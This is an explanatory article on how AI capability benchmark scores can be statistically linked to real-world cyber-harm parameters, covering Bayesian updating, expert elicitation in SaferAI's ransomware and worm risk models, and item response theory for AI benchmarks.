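# Likelihood functions linking AI capability evaluation scores to real-world harm parameters

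## Scores, harm parameters and Bayes' rule

A likelihood function gives the probability of an observation under each possible value of an unknown quantity. In work on AI risk, the observation is often a test score, and the unknown is a real-world quantity that bears on harm, such as how often criminals with AI help would succeed in breaking into a network. AI developers and outside testers regularly publish scores, but nobody can observe the criminals' success rate before the attacks happen. How much a new score should change an estimate of risk depends on the statistical link between the score and that rate.

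Suppose that an AI model solves 24 of 40 hacking exercises, and an analyst is estimating the yearly damage from ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The analyst needs the probability that a mid-level criminal group using the model gets into a small company's network. The analyst shouldn't use the model's 60% score as that probability, because the exercises are not companies and no criminal group took part in the test. The score is still relevant, since a model that solves 24 exercises is probably more useful to the group than one that solves three. But it is hard to estimate how much that difference changes the probability of a break-in.

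### Evaluations and risk models

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. It consists of a set of tasks, a way of running the system on them, and a rule for marking the results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes several sources of such evidence. A benchmark is a standardised set of tasks that can be run on many systems. In red-teaming, experts try to draw particular harmful behaviour out of one system. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI. Murray and colleagues regard red-teaming and uplift studies as the most comprehensive, but both are expensive and their results apply to one model, which a newer model soon replaces. Benchmarks are cheap to rerun, so most attempts to feed test results into risk estimates start from a benchmark score. The score is written as y, and here it is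 24 out of 40.

A basic quantitative risk model estimates harm by multiplying the frequency of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models of cyber attacks, one of which closely fits the case above. In that model, each attacker is a crime group of about ten people with about $1 million in resources, the third of five levels on a scale from hobbyists to the most capable states. The targets are companies with roughly 75 to 250 employees. If AI gives the attackers no real help, the central estimates are 10 such groups, 200 attempts per group per year, a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds technically and $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying these gives about $102 million of damage a year.

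The 6.4% is a product of probabilities for the separate steps of an attack. One step is getting into the network, which has a central estimate of 60% and a range from 25% to 90%. The 60% applies when the group has already scanned the internet and found a company running a vulnerable application; it would be far lower for a company picked at random. It is also largely a judgement, since the vulnerability statistics that Murray and colleagues consulted did not include success rates for actual break-ins. With every other factor at its central value, yearly damage would be about $43 million at 25% and $154 million at 90%. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and the figures serve here only to show how the parts of the calculation fit together.

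The probability of success at this step is a harm parameter, written p. A harm parameter is a real-world quantity in a risk model, usually the probability that a defined attacker with access to the AI succeeds at a defined step. The value of p depends on the group, the target and the starting point of the step. In the example, the baseline p and the score are both 60% by coincidence.

Risk modellers often draw these quantities as a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities and how they depend on each other. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that each node represents one variable, with its possible states and their probabilities, and each edge is an arrow to a node whose probabilities depend on the node the arrow comes from. For instance, the quality of AI-written attack code could be a node with "expert-level" as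 one of its states. The ransomware model has nodes for the number of groups, each step of the attack and the damage. When an analyst enters new evidence at one node, the software recalculates the probabilities at the others.

Jackson and colleagues reviewed AI companies' published safety frameworks and found that they generally treat a dangerous capability as yes-or-no, so that a model above the line needs safeguards and a model below it does not. Such a rule can work without any link between score and harm, but it can't be used to determine how much risk a safeguard removes, because nobody has estimated the risk. A link is necessary for the kind of claim that Murray and colleagues want to be able to make in their methodology paper, which is that a model scoring above some level implies, with 90% confidence, expected damage of more than $1 billion a year.

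### Updating on a score

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a belief about p after seeing y. It starts from a prior, the probability that the analyst gives to each value of p before seeing the score. The likelihood function then gives, for each value of p, the probability of getting exactly the score that came out. Multiplying the two and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 yields the posterior, which is the analyst's belief after seeing the score. In symbols,

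posterior(p | y) ∝ P(y | p) × prior(p),

where the bar means "given" and ∝ means "in proportion to".

In a small example with two hypotheses, either the model adds nothing at this step and p is 0.6, or it helps a lot and p is 0.8. The analyst starts with 70% on the first hypothesis and 30% on the second, and must also specify what scores to expect under each. Suppose a model too weak to help the group solves each exercise with probability 0.5, and a model strong enough to raise p to 0.8 solves each with probability 0.6. Suppose also that the exercises are equally hard and independent, which real ones are not. The binomial formula then gives the probability of exactly 24 successes in 40 under each hypothesis.

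| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of 24 out of 40 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.51 |
| p = 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.128 | 0.038 | 0.49 |

Both probabilities in the third column are small, as they would be for any exact score out of 40. Only their ratio, the Bayes factor, affects the result. It is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, here 0.128/0.057, or about 2.2. After seeing the score, the analyst raises the probability that the model helps a lot from 30% to 49%. The average value of p rises from 0.66 to about 0.70. If nothing else in the ransomware model changed, expected damage would rise from about $113 million to about $119 million a year.

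The 0.128 in the likelihood column is the probability of the score if p equals 0.8. The probability that p equals 0.8 given the score is the posterior, 0.49. The two likelihoods do not add up to 1, and need not, because each is calculated under a different hypothesis. Confusing the likelihood with the posterior is a common mistake, and it matters here because in elicited risk models, such as those of Murray and colleagues, experts estimate the probability of success given the score, not the probability of the score given p.

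The example also depends heavily on the solve rates of 0.5 and 0.6, which no test supplied. If the first were 0.55, so that a model of no use to the group still did nearly as well on the exercises, the Bayes factor would fall to about 1.2 and the posterior for p = 0.8 would be 34%, barely above the prior. If the two solve rates were equal, the factor would be exactly 1, and a score of 24 out of 40 would give the analyst no reason to change the probabilities. The three cases have the same score but assume different relations between doing well on the exercises and being useful to a criminal group. Most of the difficulty in using scores as evidence about harm lies in justifying an assumption about that relation.

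### The other meaning of "likelihood"

Risk managers use "likelihood" in a different sense. The computer security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as the "chance of something happening", a definition taken from international standards. The glossary also defines it as a weighted factor based on a subjective analysis of whether a threat can exploit a vulnerability. The term is deliberately broad. According to a note in the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) entry on likelihood, English speakers often take "probability" as a narrowly mathematical term, whereas a likelihood in risk management may be subjective or objective and expressed in words or numbers.

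In practice this kind of likelihood is a rating, typically used in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. In NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, organisations rate how likely an adversary is to start an attack and how likely the attack is to do damage once started. They then choose how to combine the two ratings, and may take the higher, the lower or a weighted average. If the ratings were probabilities, they would have to be multiplied. If an attack starts with probability 0.5 and, once started, does damage with probability 0.5, the chance of a damaging attack is 0.25, whereas taking the higher of the two would give 0.5. According to a footnote in the guide, quoted in FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30*, a critique of the guide's scoring tables, its "likelihood" is a score and not likelihood in the strict sense.

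*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes BenchRisk, a system for rating AI benchmarks. It draws on the documentation of 26 benchmarks to identify 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead its users, and 196 measures against them. Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1.0, the worst case. Risk is severity times likelihood, and a benchmark earns points when its designers have taken measures that reduce either or both. For example, letting developers run the benchmark as often as they like is a failure mode with a severity of 0.8. The safety benchmark AILuminate restricts such runs, which the raters judged to cut the likelihood by 0.7. The risk drops from 0.80 to 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and earns no points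 on this item.

McGregor and colleagues state that risk assessors do not define a likelihood function in the statistical sense, but assign scores from evidence, judgement and experience. This seems reasonable for BenchRisk, which is meant to help designers decide which flaws to fix first and to tell users when to be wary. The scores are somewhat noisy. When five of the co-authors separately judged which of the 196 measures one benchmark had adopted, all five agreed on 117, and overall agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

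But a BenchRisk likelihood cannot go into Bayes' rule. The remaining 0.3 for AILuminate is a judgement of how probable it is that a flaw will do damage. It does not give the probability of any particular score under any value of p. An analyst can still use BenchRisk as a warning about where a score may go wrong. All 26 benchmarks carried significant risk on at least one of its five dimensions (comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity). To turn such a warning into a weaker Bayes factor, the analyst would have to work out how the flaw changes the scores expected under each hypothesis.

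### The chain from score to harm

The example above jumped straight from p to the score. In reality several quantities lie between them, and others lie between p and the damage:

score y – ability shown in the test θ – elicitation gap δ – success at one step p – completed attack – harm

The ability θ (theta) is the level of skill behind the model's pattern of right and wrong answers, as the model displayed it under the conditions of the test. The elicitation gap δ (delta) is the difference between that and what a capable user could get from the same model. Together, θ and δ determine what an attacker has to work with. A completed attack requires success at every necessary step, and harm depends further on how many attacks there are and what each one costs. Something can go wrong at every link:

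- Between y and θ, luck, faulty marking or answers that leaked into the training data can move the score while the ability stays where it was.
- Between θ and δ, testers may get less out of a model than a determined attacker would, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a common failing of current tests.
- Between δ and p, the model's full ability may still count for little, because real networks, defenders and criminals differ from those that the exercises assume.
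- Between p and a completed attack, the steps may tend to succeed or fail together, so that multiplying separately estimated probabilities gives the wrong total.
- Between a completed attack and harm, AI may change the number of attempts or the damage per success in ways that a score relevant to p does not reveal.

Influence does not run along this chain from left to right. The score has no effect on the criminal group's chances; both the score and the chances depend on what the model can do. A likelihood for p therefore has to pass through θ:

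P(y | p) = ∫ P(y | θ) P(θ | p) dθ.

The first factor inside the integral is the probability of the score for a model of a given ability, which depends on test design and can be studied by running more tests. The second is the probability that a model displays that ability in the test, given that the group using it succeeds with probability p. This factor accounts for every difference between the exercises and a real company's network. It also accounts for the elicitation gap, since a model may have a modest θ but a high p if attackers can use it far better than the testers did. The formula assumes that, once θ is known, p provides no further information about the score. That assumption would fail if, for instance, a hidden flaw in the test setup also affected the group's own use of the model. In the numerical example, the solve rates of 0.5 and 0.6 replaced the second factor, with a single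 ability for each value of p.

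## Elicited mappings and true likelihood functions

Current cyber risk models mostly rely on expert judgement to convert a benchmark score into a harm parameter. At SaferAI, the research organisation behind both papers by Murray and colleagues discussed above, researchers ask cybersecurity specialists to estimate the probability that a defined attacker succeeds at a defined step, given access to an AI that can solve benchmark tasks up to a stated difficulty. The specialists' answer is a value of the harm parameter p given the benchmark score y, whereas a likelihood function gives the probability of y given p. An analyst who substitutes one for the other will get wrong results.

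### From test results to a question for experts

SaferAI's models use two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, which are security puzzles from hacking competitions, and lists the fastest human team's time for each. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders who report weaknesses. In the nine-scenario study, Murray and colleagues picked these two from more than 20 cyber benchmarks. They rejected most of the others for using multiple-choice questions or relying on a language model to mark the answers. Cybench generally informs steps that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench informs steps that involve breaking into working systems. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, although some of the nine scenarios begin with phishing.

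The experts read a description of one task, rather than a percentage score, and assume that it is the hardest one the AI can solve. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues take this to mean that the AI solves this task and all easier ones more than nine times out of ten, and mostly fails on harder ones. This gives the experts something concrete to think about. But an analyst with a real result, such as 24 out of 40, must convert it into a position in the difficulty ranking before using the mapping, and different models do not solve the tasks in the same order. Also, once a model solves every task, the mapping has no higher entry for a stronger model.

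Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025), a proposal from a company that tests AI models for security risks, uses a different rule for condensing results. Testers run each task several times, plot the success rate against difficulty, and find the difficulty at which the curve drops below a chosen threshold, such as 10%. If a model's success rates on five levels of increasing difficulty were 100%, 95%, 60%, 15% and 0%, SaferAI's convention would put it at level 2 and the 10% threshold would put it at level 4. The better description depends on the attacker. An attacker who can retry easily and see at once whether an attempt worked may need only a 10% success rate, but one who would be exposed by the first failure needs a much higher rate.

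Irregular then compares the levels with the requirements of a threat model, which is an account of how a particular kind of attack would work. Several combinations of abilities may each be enough for one attack, and an AI poses the risk if it meets all the requirements of at least one combination. This rule works without a likelihood function but doesn't give a value of p. Irregular leaves the threat models to separate work, so whoever sets the required levels still has to justify the link between test and harm.

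### Why the direction matters

An expert who answers SaferAI's question starts with some opinion about how useful AI is to criminals, and then adjusts it in view of the task. If the expert reasons consistently, the answer has the form

elicited(p | y) ∝ P(y | p) × expert's prior(p).

An expert's elicited answer is already a posterior, so it includes the expert's prior. An analyst who mistakes it for a likelihood and multiplies it by their own prior therefore includes two priors in the calculation. An analyst who wants to adopt the expert's view should use the answer without multiplying it by a prior.

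The likelihood can be recovered if the expert's prior is known. In the ransomware example, either the AI adds nothing and p is 0.6, or it helps a lot and p is 0.8. Suppose the expert gives p = 0.8 a probability of 30% before hearing any test result, which is odds of 0.43. Dividing the expert's odds after each result by 0.43 gives the likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, that the expert implicitly assigned to that result. A second analyst who starts at 10% can then multiply their own odds by this ratio.

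| Hardest task solved | Expert's probability of p = 0.8 | Expert's odds | Likelihood ratio | Sceptic's probability, using the ratio | Sceptic's probability, using the expert's odds by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 15% | 0.18 | 0.41 | 4% | 2% |
| Medium | 30% | 0.43 | 1.0 | 10% | 5% |
| Hard | 60% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 28% | 14% |

The middle row shows the mistake most clearly. The expert did not change their mind after the medium result, so that result carries no information and the sceptic should stay at 10%. The wrong calculation halves the sceptic's probability anyway, because it treats the expert's prior as evidence.

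The baseline that SaferAI's experts receive is the attacker's chance of success without AI. It differs from the prior, which is the expert's estimate for an attacker who has a particular AI whose test results nobody has seen yet. An expert could accept a baseline of 60% while expecting most new models to raise it. Asking the expert how probable each test result is for the AI under discussion would provide the missing prior. The expert's estimates of the attacker's success given each result, averaged with those probabilities as weights, must equal the prior. In the example, probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% for the easy, medium and hard results give the prior of 30%, since 0.5 × 15% + 0.25 × 30% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%.

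None of this makes SaferAI's own calculation wrong. In the nine-scenario study, Murray and colleagues place the score at the top of the network, with arrows from it to the steps of the attack. They fix the score at its observed value and use the elicited probabilities unchanged, without a further prior.

Elicited answers are hard to combine when two pieces of evidence bear on the same step. Suppose the expert would say 60% after a hard result on one benchmark and also 60% after a hard result on another. If the two results are independent once p is known, each has a ratio of 3.5, and together they raise the odds from 0.43 to 5.25, a probability of 84%. Averaging the two answers would leave it at 60%, and multiplying their odds would give 69%. Real benchmark results overlap, since the same skills help on both, so the right figure is probably below 84%, but the elicited answers alone do not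 determine it. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by assigning one benchmark to each parameter. Asking experts about every pair of scores would square the number of questions.

### The Cybench pilot

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, first tried the method on a single step, in which a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large American company must develop and deploy malware there. Forecasters in another study had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The organisers chose five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each task, they asked experts to estimate the group's chance of success with help from an AI if that task was the hardest it could solve. Seven experts finished the two-hour online workshop,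 and the organisers later dropped answers from two who had misread the question.

The experts estimated a 30–35% chance of success with the models then available and a 40–65% chance with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. For the easiest task, all final answers were between 25.5% and 30%. For the fourth task, which had taken the fastest team about four hours, three of the five remaining experts answered 55–60% and two answered 33%.

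The clusters matched the experts' two discussion groups. Members of the first group argued that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI that solves such hard problems would help them a great deal. Members of the second argued that the tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware work involves many connected problems, and that few people know how to use a language model effectively for it. One member of the first group moved from 40% to 55% on the fourth task after the discussion. Because the experts influenced each other this much within each group, their five answers provide less information than five independent opinions would.

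The second group gave two kinds of reasons. The first, that puzzles differ from real work, is about the likelihood, since it implies that a model could score well whether or not it helps criminals. The second, that few criminals can use the tools well, is a reason for a low prior whatever the score. The elicited answers combine both kinds of reason.

The published estimates allow a rough attempt to separate disagreement over priors from disagreement over what each task shows. Suppose that AI either leaves the chance of success at 25% or raises it to 65%. On the fourth task, the first group's average of 58% corresponds to odds of 5 to 1 that the AI helps, and the second group's 33% to odds of 1 to 4, a 20-fold difference. If the groups disagreed only in their priors, the difference would be equally large on every task. For the same five people on the first three tasks, the difference is about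 6-fold, 11-fold and 4-fold. The larger difference on the fourth task may mean that the groups disagreed about what that harder task shows, but with so few people it could just as well be noise.

The wording was also ambiguous. According to Murray and colleagues, participants in the pilot wanted to know how strong the company's defences were and whether the AI could solve the task once or consistently. Some felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Raising estimates for that reason would exaggerate how much a better score changes p.

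### Nine scenarios and simulated experts

The larger study of December 2025 covers nine attack scenarios, from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part worked on only one scenario, the running example of ransomware attacks on small companies.

Like the pilot, the study followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Experts answer alone, discuss their reasons, and answer again, and the organisers combine the second answers mathematically without requiring agreement. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. With ten factors in the model and five tasks per benchmark, that made 50 such sets of answers in each round. The ranges express how unsure an expert is about p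 once the score is known, whereas a likelihood function would need to show how much scores vary for a given p.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew with task difficulty. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, are not capped at 1. For one factor, one expert gave the same estimate for all five tasks. If that was a considered view, the expert's likelihood ratio for every result was 1. Estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench tasks than with Cybench tasks. BountyBench may be more relevant to real attacks, or the five tasks chosen from it may cover a wider range of difficulty.

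For the other eight scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five descriptions of specialists to imitate. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare the two, the simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These errors compound because the risk model multiplies its factors. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each 70% too low, the total would be less than 3% of what it should be. In the study, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some comparisons more than ten times the simulated one.

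The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task than for an easier one, although the prompt stated that the AI could do both. In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected damage fell below the baseline when attackers used the AI of the time. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools might hinder skilled attackers. But they also tended to replace wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which by itself lowers the average, so part of the apparent fall in risk is unrelated to the benchmark score.

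Even perfect agreement between simulated and human experts would show only that a language model can reproduce human judgement. Murray and colleagues ask experts because, as they acknowledge, there is "no objectively verifiable data that links performance on a benchmark score to uplift". They would prefer controlled uplift studies, but a study with state spies as participants would not be realistic.

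Researchers could check some of the elicited predictions later. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues mention a predicted rise in double-extortion attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench. In these attacks, criminals both lock and steal the victim's data. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice. It would still be hard to attribute the rise to AI of a particular ability, since models and attack rates are changing at the same time.

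### Narrow questions or one broad one

Instead of asking about each step of an attack, organisers could tell experts everything they know about a new AI model and ask how much damage it would cause in a year. Two benchmark scores leave out most of what testers learn about a model, so experts would have more information. They could also account for reactions that a fixed chain of factors omits, such as criminals attacking more often when attacks pay well, defenders spending more as losses mount, and the easiest victims running out. Any of these could change the total by more than an error in one step would. If experts agree on every narrow question but still disagree about total damage, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, a choice the organisers made for them when they drew the network.

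The main argument for splitting questions up is that people find narrow questions easier to answer, as experts in SaferAI's workshops reported. Older research on elicitation also tends to favour splitting, though it did not study models of this kind. When a question is broad, two experts may disagree about numbers because they have different attacks in mind. A chain of factors also shows where the risk comes from, which a defender needs to know when deciding what to protect first. Still, Murray and colleagues concede in the methodology paper that splitting can go too far. Experts often have a sense of how an operation usually turns out that they cannot divide among its parts, and their separate estimates may not together describe any single plausible attack.

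These two methods can be used together to check each other's results. Halstead and Righetti (2026) did this in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The paper focuses on worms that destroy or lock data, such as NotPetya, which Halstead and Righetti estimate caused about $10 billion of damage in 2017. Their risk model multiplies three factors for each class of attacker: the capability to launch such a worm, the willingness to do so, and the damage. They asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records about the first two factors and supplied the damage estimates themselves. They also asked the respondents directly about the total risk. The two waves of the pilot survey had 21 and 17 respondents.

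All these estimates were conditional on a hypothetical study finding, at the end of 2025, that access to the best AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers, working alone for three months, to develop the kind of powerful exploit that such a worm needs. Assuming also that anyone can download the AI without safeguards, the risk model implied that expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1–10 billion a year. The direct estimates put the risk at about three to five times the baseline. Halstead and Righetti advise readers to treat the figures as orders of magnitude. The typical expert, the typical forecaster and the two authors broadly agreed on the size of the risk, but respondents differed widely on individual factors, such as how willing states would be to launch a worm. This is some evidence that narrow questions don't always make agreement easier.

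The worm estimates are still estimates of risk given a test result, so they include the respondents' priors. But the imagined result is much closer to the harm parameter than a benchmark score is, and the likelihood for such a study is easier to write down. If five of 20 hackers succeeded, the binomial probability of that result would be 0.20 for a true success rate of 25% and 0.03 for a rate of 10%, a Bayes factor of about 6. No comparable formula links solving 24 puzzles to a criminal group's success rate.

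The drawback is that somebody has to run the study. The median expert in the survey expected AI to reach the 25% mark in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved far better at developing exploits than earlier models, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both forecasts conservative. They could not rule out that a freely available Mythos without safeguards would meet the condition. A benchmark score would not show whether it does, because the condition concerns what hackers achieve with the AI.

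### Separating opinion from evidence

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues proposed Bayesian networks that can keep an expert's prior separate from later data. They suggest treating an expert's estimate as a small imaginary sample, whose size depends on how confident the expert is. An estimate of 80% for success at a step, with a weight of 10, counts as 8 successes and 2 failures. If incident records later show 12 successes in 20 real attempts, the combined estimate is 20 out of 30, or 67%. The expert's opinion is explicitly the prior, the records supply the likelihood, and each enters the calculation once.

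This works because the records count what the expert estimated, which benchmark tasks do not. Entering 24 solved exercises out of 40 in the same way would give 32 out of 50, or 64%, but it would treat every exercise as an attempted break-in at a company. Jackson and colleagues want evaluation results to inform the nodes of the network, but leave the exact method of combining different kinds of evidence to future research.

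One could reverse SaferAI's arrows so that the score and the attacker's chance of success both depend on a node for the model's ability θ. The table at the score node would then hold a true likelihood, which testers can estimate by running many models on many tasks. The table linking ability to the attacker's success would still have to come from experts or studies of people using the AI.

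## Inferring a latent ability from test answers

Item response theory gives the probability of each test answer, y, as a function of the test-taker's ability, θ. This ability is latent, meaning that nobody can observe it directly. The probability, P(y | θ), is the first true likelihood in the chain from score to harm. Educational testers developed the theory for human exams, and researchers now apply it to AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each task as an "item".

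### The probability of an answer pattern

The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model, also called the Rasch model. It describes each item by a single number, its difficulty b:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. If ability is one unit higher it is 73%, and if it is two units higher, 88%. The two-parameter version adds the item's discrimination, a:

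P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)).

An item's discrimination, *a*, determines how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the item's difficulty, *b*. When *a* is near zero, the item hardly separates strong models from weak ones. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) found in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* that many such items have a wrong answer key.

Suppose a test has three hacking exercises. The easy one has b = −1 and a = 1, the medium one b = 0 and a = 2, and the hard one b = 2 and a = 1. If the answers are independent once θ is known, the probability of a pattern of answers is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers.

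| θ | Solves easy | Solves medium | Solves hard | Solves easy and medium only | Solves all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

At θ = 1, for example, the probability of solving the first two exercises and failing the third is 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.73, or about 0.57. The fifth column gives this probability at each θ, which is the likelihood function for that pattern. It peaks at θ of about 1.1, which is the maximum likelihood estimate of the AI model's ability.

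A model that solved the easy and hard exercises but failed the medium one would also score two out of three, but its ability estimate would be only about 0.1. The medium exercise counts twice as much as the others because it has twice their discrimination. Its difficulty doesn't affect its weight. In the one-parameter version, all exercises count equally, so two models with the same total on the same exercises always get the same estimate. When a developer publishes only the total, an analyst can calculate its likelihood by adding the probabilities of all the answer patterns that produce it. For two out of three at θ = 1, the likelihood is 0.62.

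Researchers usually estimate a and b by running many AI models on the same items and fitting all the abilities and item parameters together. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, did this for eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. They found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, which favours the two-parameter version. But 192 test-takers is few by the standards of human exams, and extra parameters can fit noise. When they split the models into two halves, the 25 AdvBench items that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Adding priors that pull extreme values towards the middle raised this to 68%.

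### What a perfect score leaves open

The last column of the table has no peak. A perfect score is always more probable at a higher ability, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. The score is still evidence against low abilities, since it is about four times as probable at θ = 4 as at θ = 1. But it is only 1.1 times as probable at θ = 6 as at θ = 4, so it gives a soft lower bound on ability and almost no information about how far above that bound the model is.

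The item information function expresses the same point. It measures how much an item adds to the precision of the estimate at a given ability:

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

An item is most informative when θ = b, where the model has an even chance of solving it and its information is a²/4. Information from independent items adds up, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. At θ = 1, the three exercises provide a total information of 0.72, so the standard error is about 1.2. At θ = 5, the total is 0.05 and the standard error is 4.6, which is larger than the range of difficulty on the test.

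Suppose a criminal group's chance of breaking into a network were 60% with an AI of ability 4 and 80% with one of ability 6. That difference would matter a great deal to a risk estimate, but a perfect score on these exercises would barely shift the odds between the two abilities. A test with this limitation is called saturated. Statistical software can still give a finite ability estimate for a model with a perfect score, for instance by adding a prior on θ. The prior then almost entirely determines the upper end of the estimate.

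Real benchmarks often become saturated. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined four sets of harmful requests in HELM Safety, a widely used safety suite. On three of them the average pass rate across models was between 92% and 94%, and only the fourth, HarmBench, varied enough for the researchers to analyse its items. Saturation can also affect the item parameters. If no model in the calibration group solves an item, the data show only that the item is too hard for all of them. Hofmann and colleagues note that their method in effect gives all such items the same maximum difficulty, so it cannot measure fine differences among later models that solve some of them.

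### One scale for many benchmarks

Harder tests postpone saturation, but then old and new models end up with scores on different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They used the two-parameter curve with whole benchmarks in place of items:

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. Not every model needs to have taken every benchmark. If one model has taken only an old test and another only a new one, a third model that took both can link them. The researchers kept only models with results on more than three benchmarks, so that there would be enough such links.

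On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% and 88%. On real benchmarks with more than 25 results, the predictions explained an average of 71% of the variance in scores. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. They also relate capability to time horizons, which measure a task's difficulty by how long humans take to complete it.

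This makes it possible to track progress well beyond the range of any one test, but the method doesn't quite provide a likelihood. Ho and colleagues chose the parameters that minimise squared errors in average scores, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. The fit gives an expected score for each model, but not the probability of scores around it. An analyst could assume normally distributed errors of equal size, but that assumption fails near 0% and 100%, where scores have little room to vary. The estimates also depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give the same questions twice the weight. The newest benchmarks, on which nearly all models did badly, probably look harder than they are, because their results come from the flat part of the curve.

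### Choosing items to suit the model

Testers can also use the information function to test more efficiently. In Fluid Benchmarking, a method from Hofmann and colleagues, the tester gives a model one item, estimates the model's ability, and then picks the item with the most information at that estimate. The tester repeats these steps until the budget runs out, so weak models get easier items and strong models get harder ones. The researchers calibrated the items on 102 models and tried the method on six others at many points in their training.

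They checked whether a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another meant to test the same capability. The predicted rank was off by 20 places on average when they used accuracy on ten random items, and by 10 when they used ability estimated from ten adaptively chosen items. With 500 items, the errors were closer, at 9.1 and 8.3 places respectively. Much of the improvement in prediction came from replacing accuracy with ability, while choosing items adaptively did more to reduce fluctuations from one point in training to the next. Adaptive selection also selected fewer mislabelled questions. Samples of 100 items from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, contained 0.01 mislabelled items on average when chosen adaptively and 0.75 when chosen at random.

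Needing fewer items is an advantage when testing for dangerous capabilities, where a single exercise may take an AI agent hours. But the check Hofmann and colleagues used compares benchmarks with each other. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used adaptive testing to cut the cost of several safety benchmarks by 97–99%, and they point out that a short test can reproduce the full test's result without showing that either predicts safety in deployment.

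### One ability or several

All the formulas so far describe a model by a single number, which is a reasonable first approximation for general capability tests. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few underlying variables that explain many correlated scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted withheld answers at least as well as any of the other five.

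These shares depend on which models are in the pool. When the pool ranges from very weak to very strong models, the strong ones do better at nearly everything, so the general factor looks large. Risk assessments usually concern a few models near the top, where specialised skills may matter more. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability score predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images. If hacking depends more on programming than on vision, a single general θ would understate how useful such a model would be to a criminal group.

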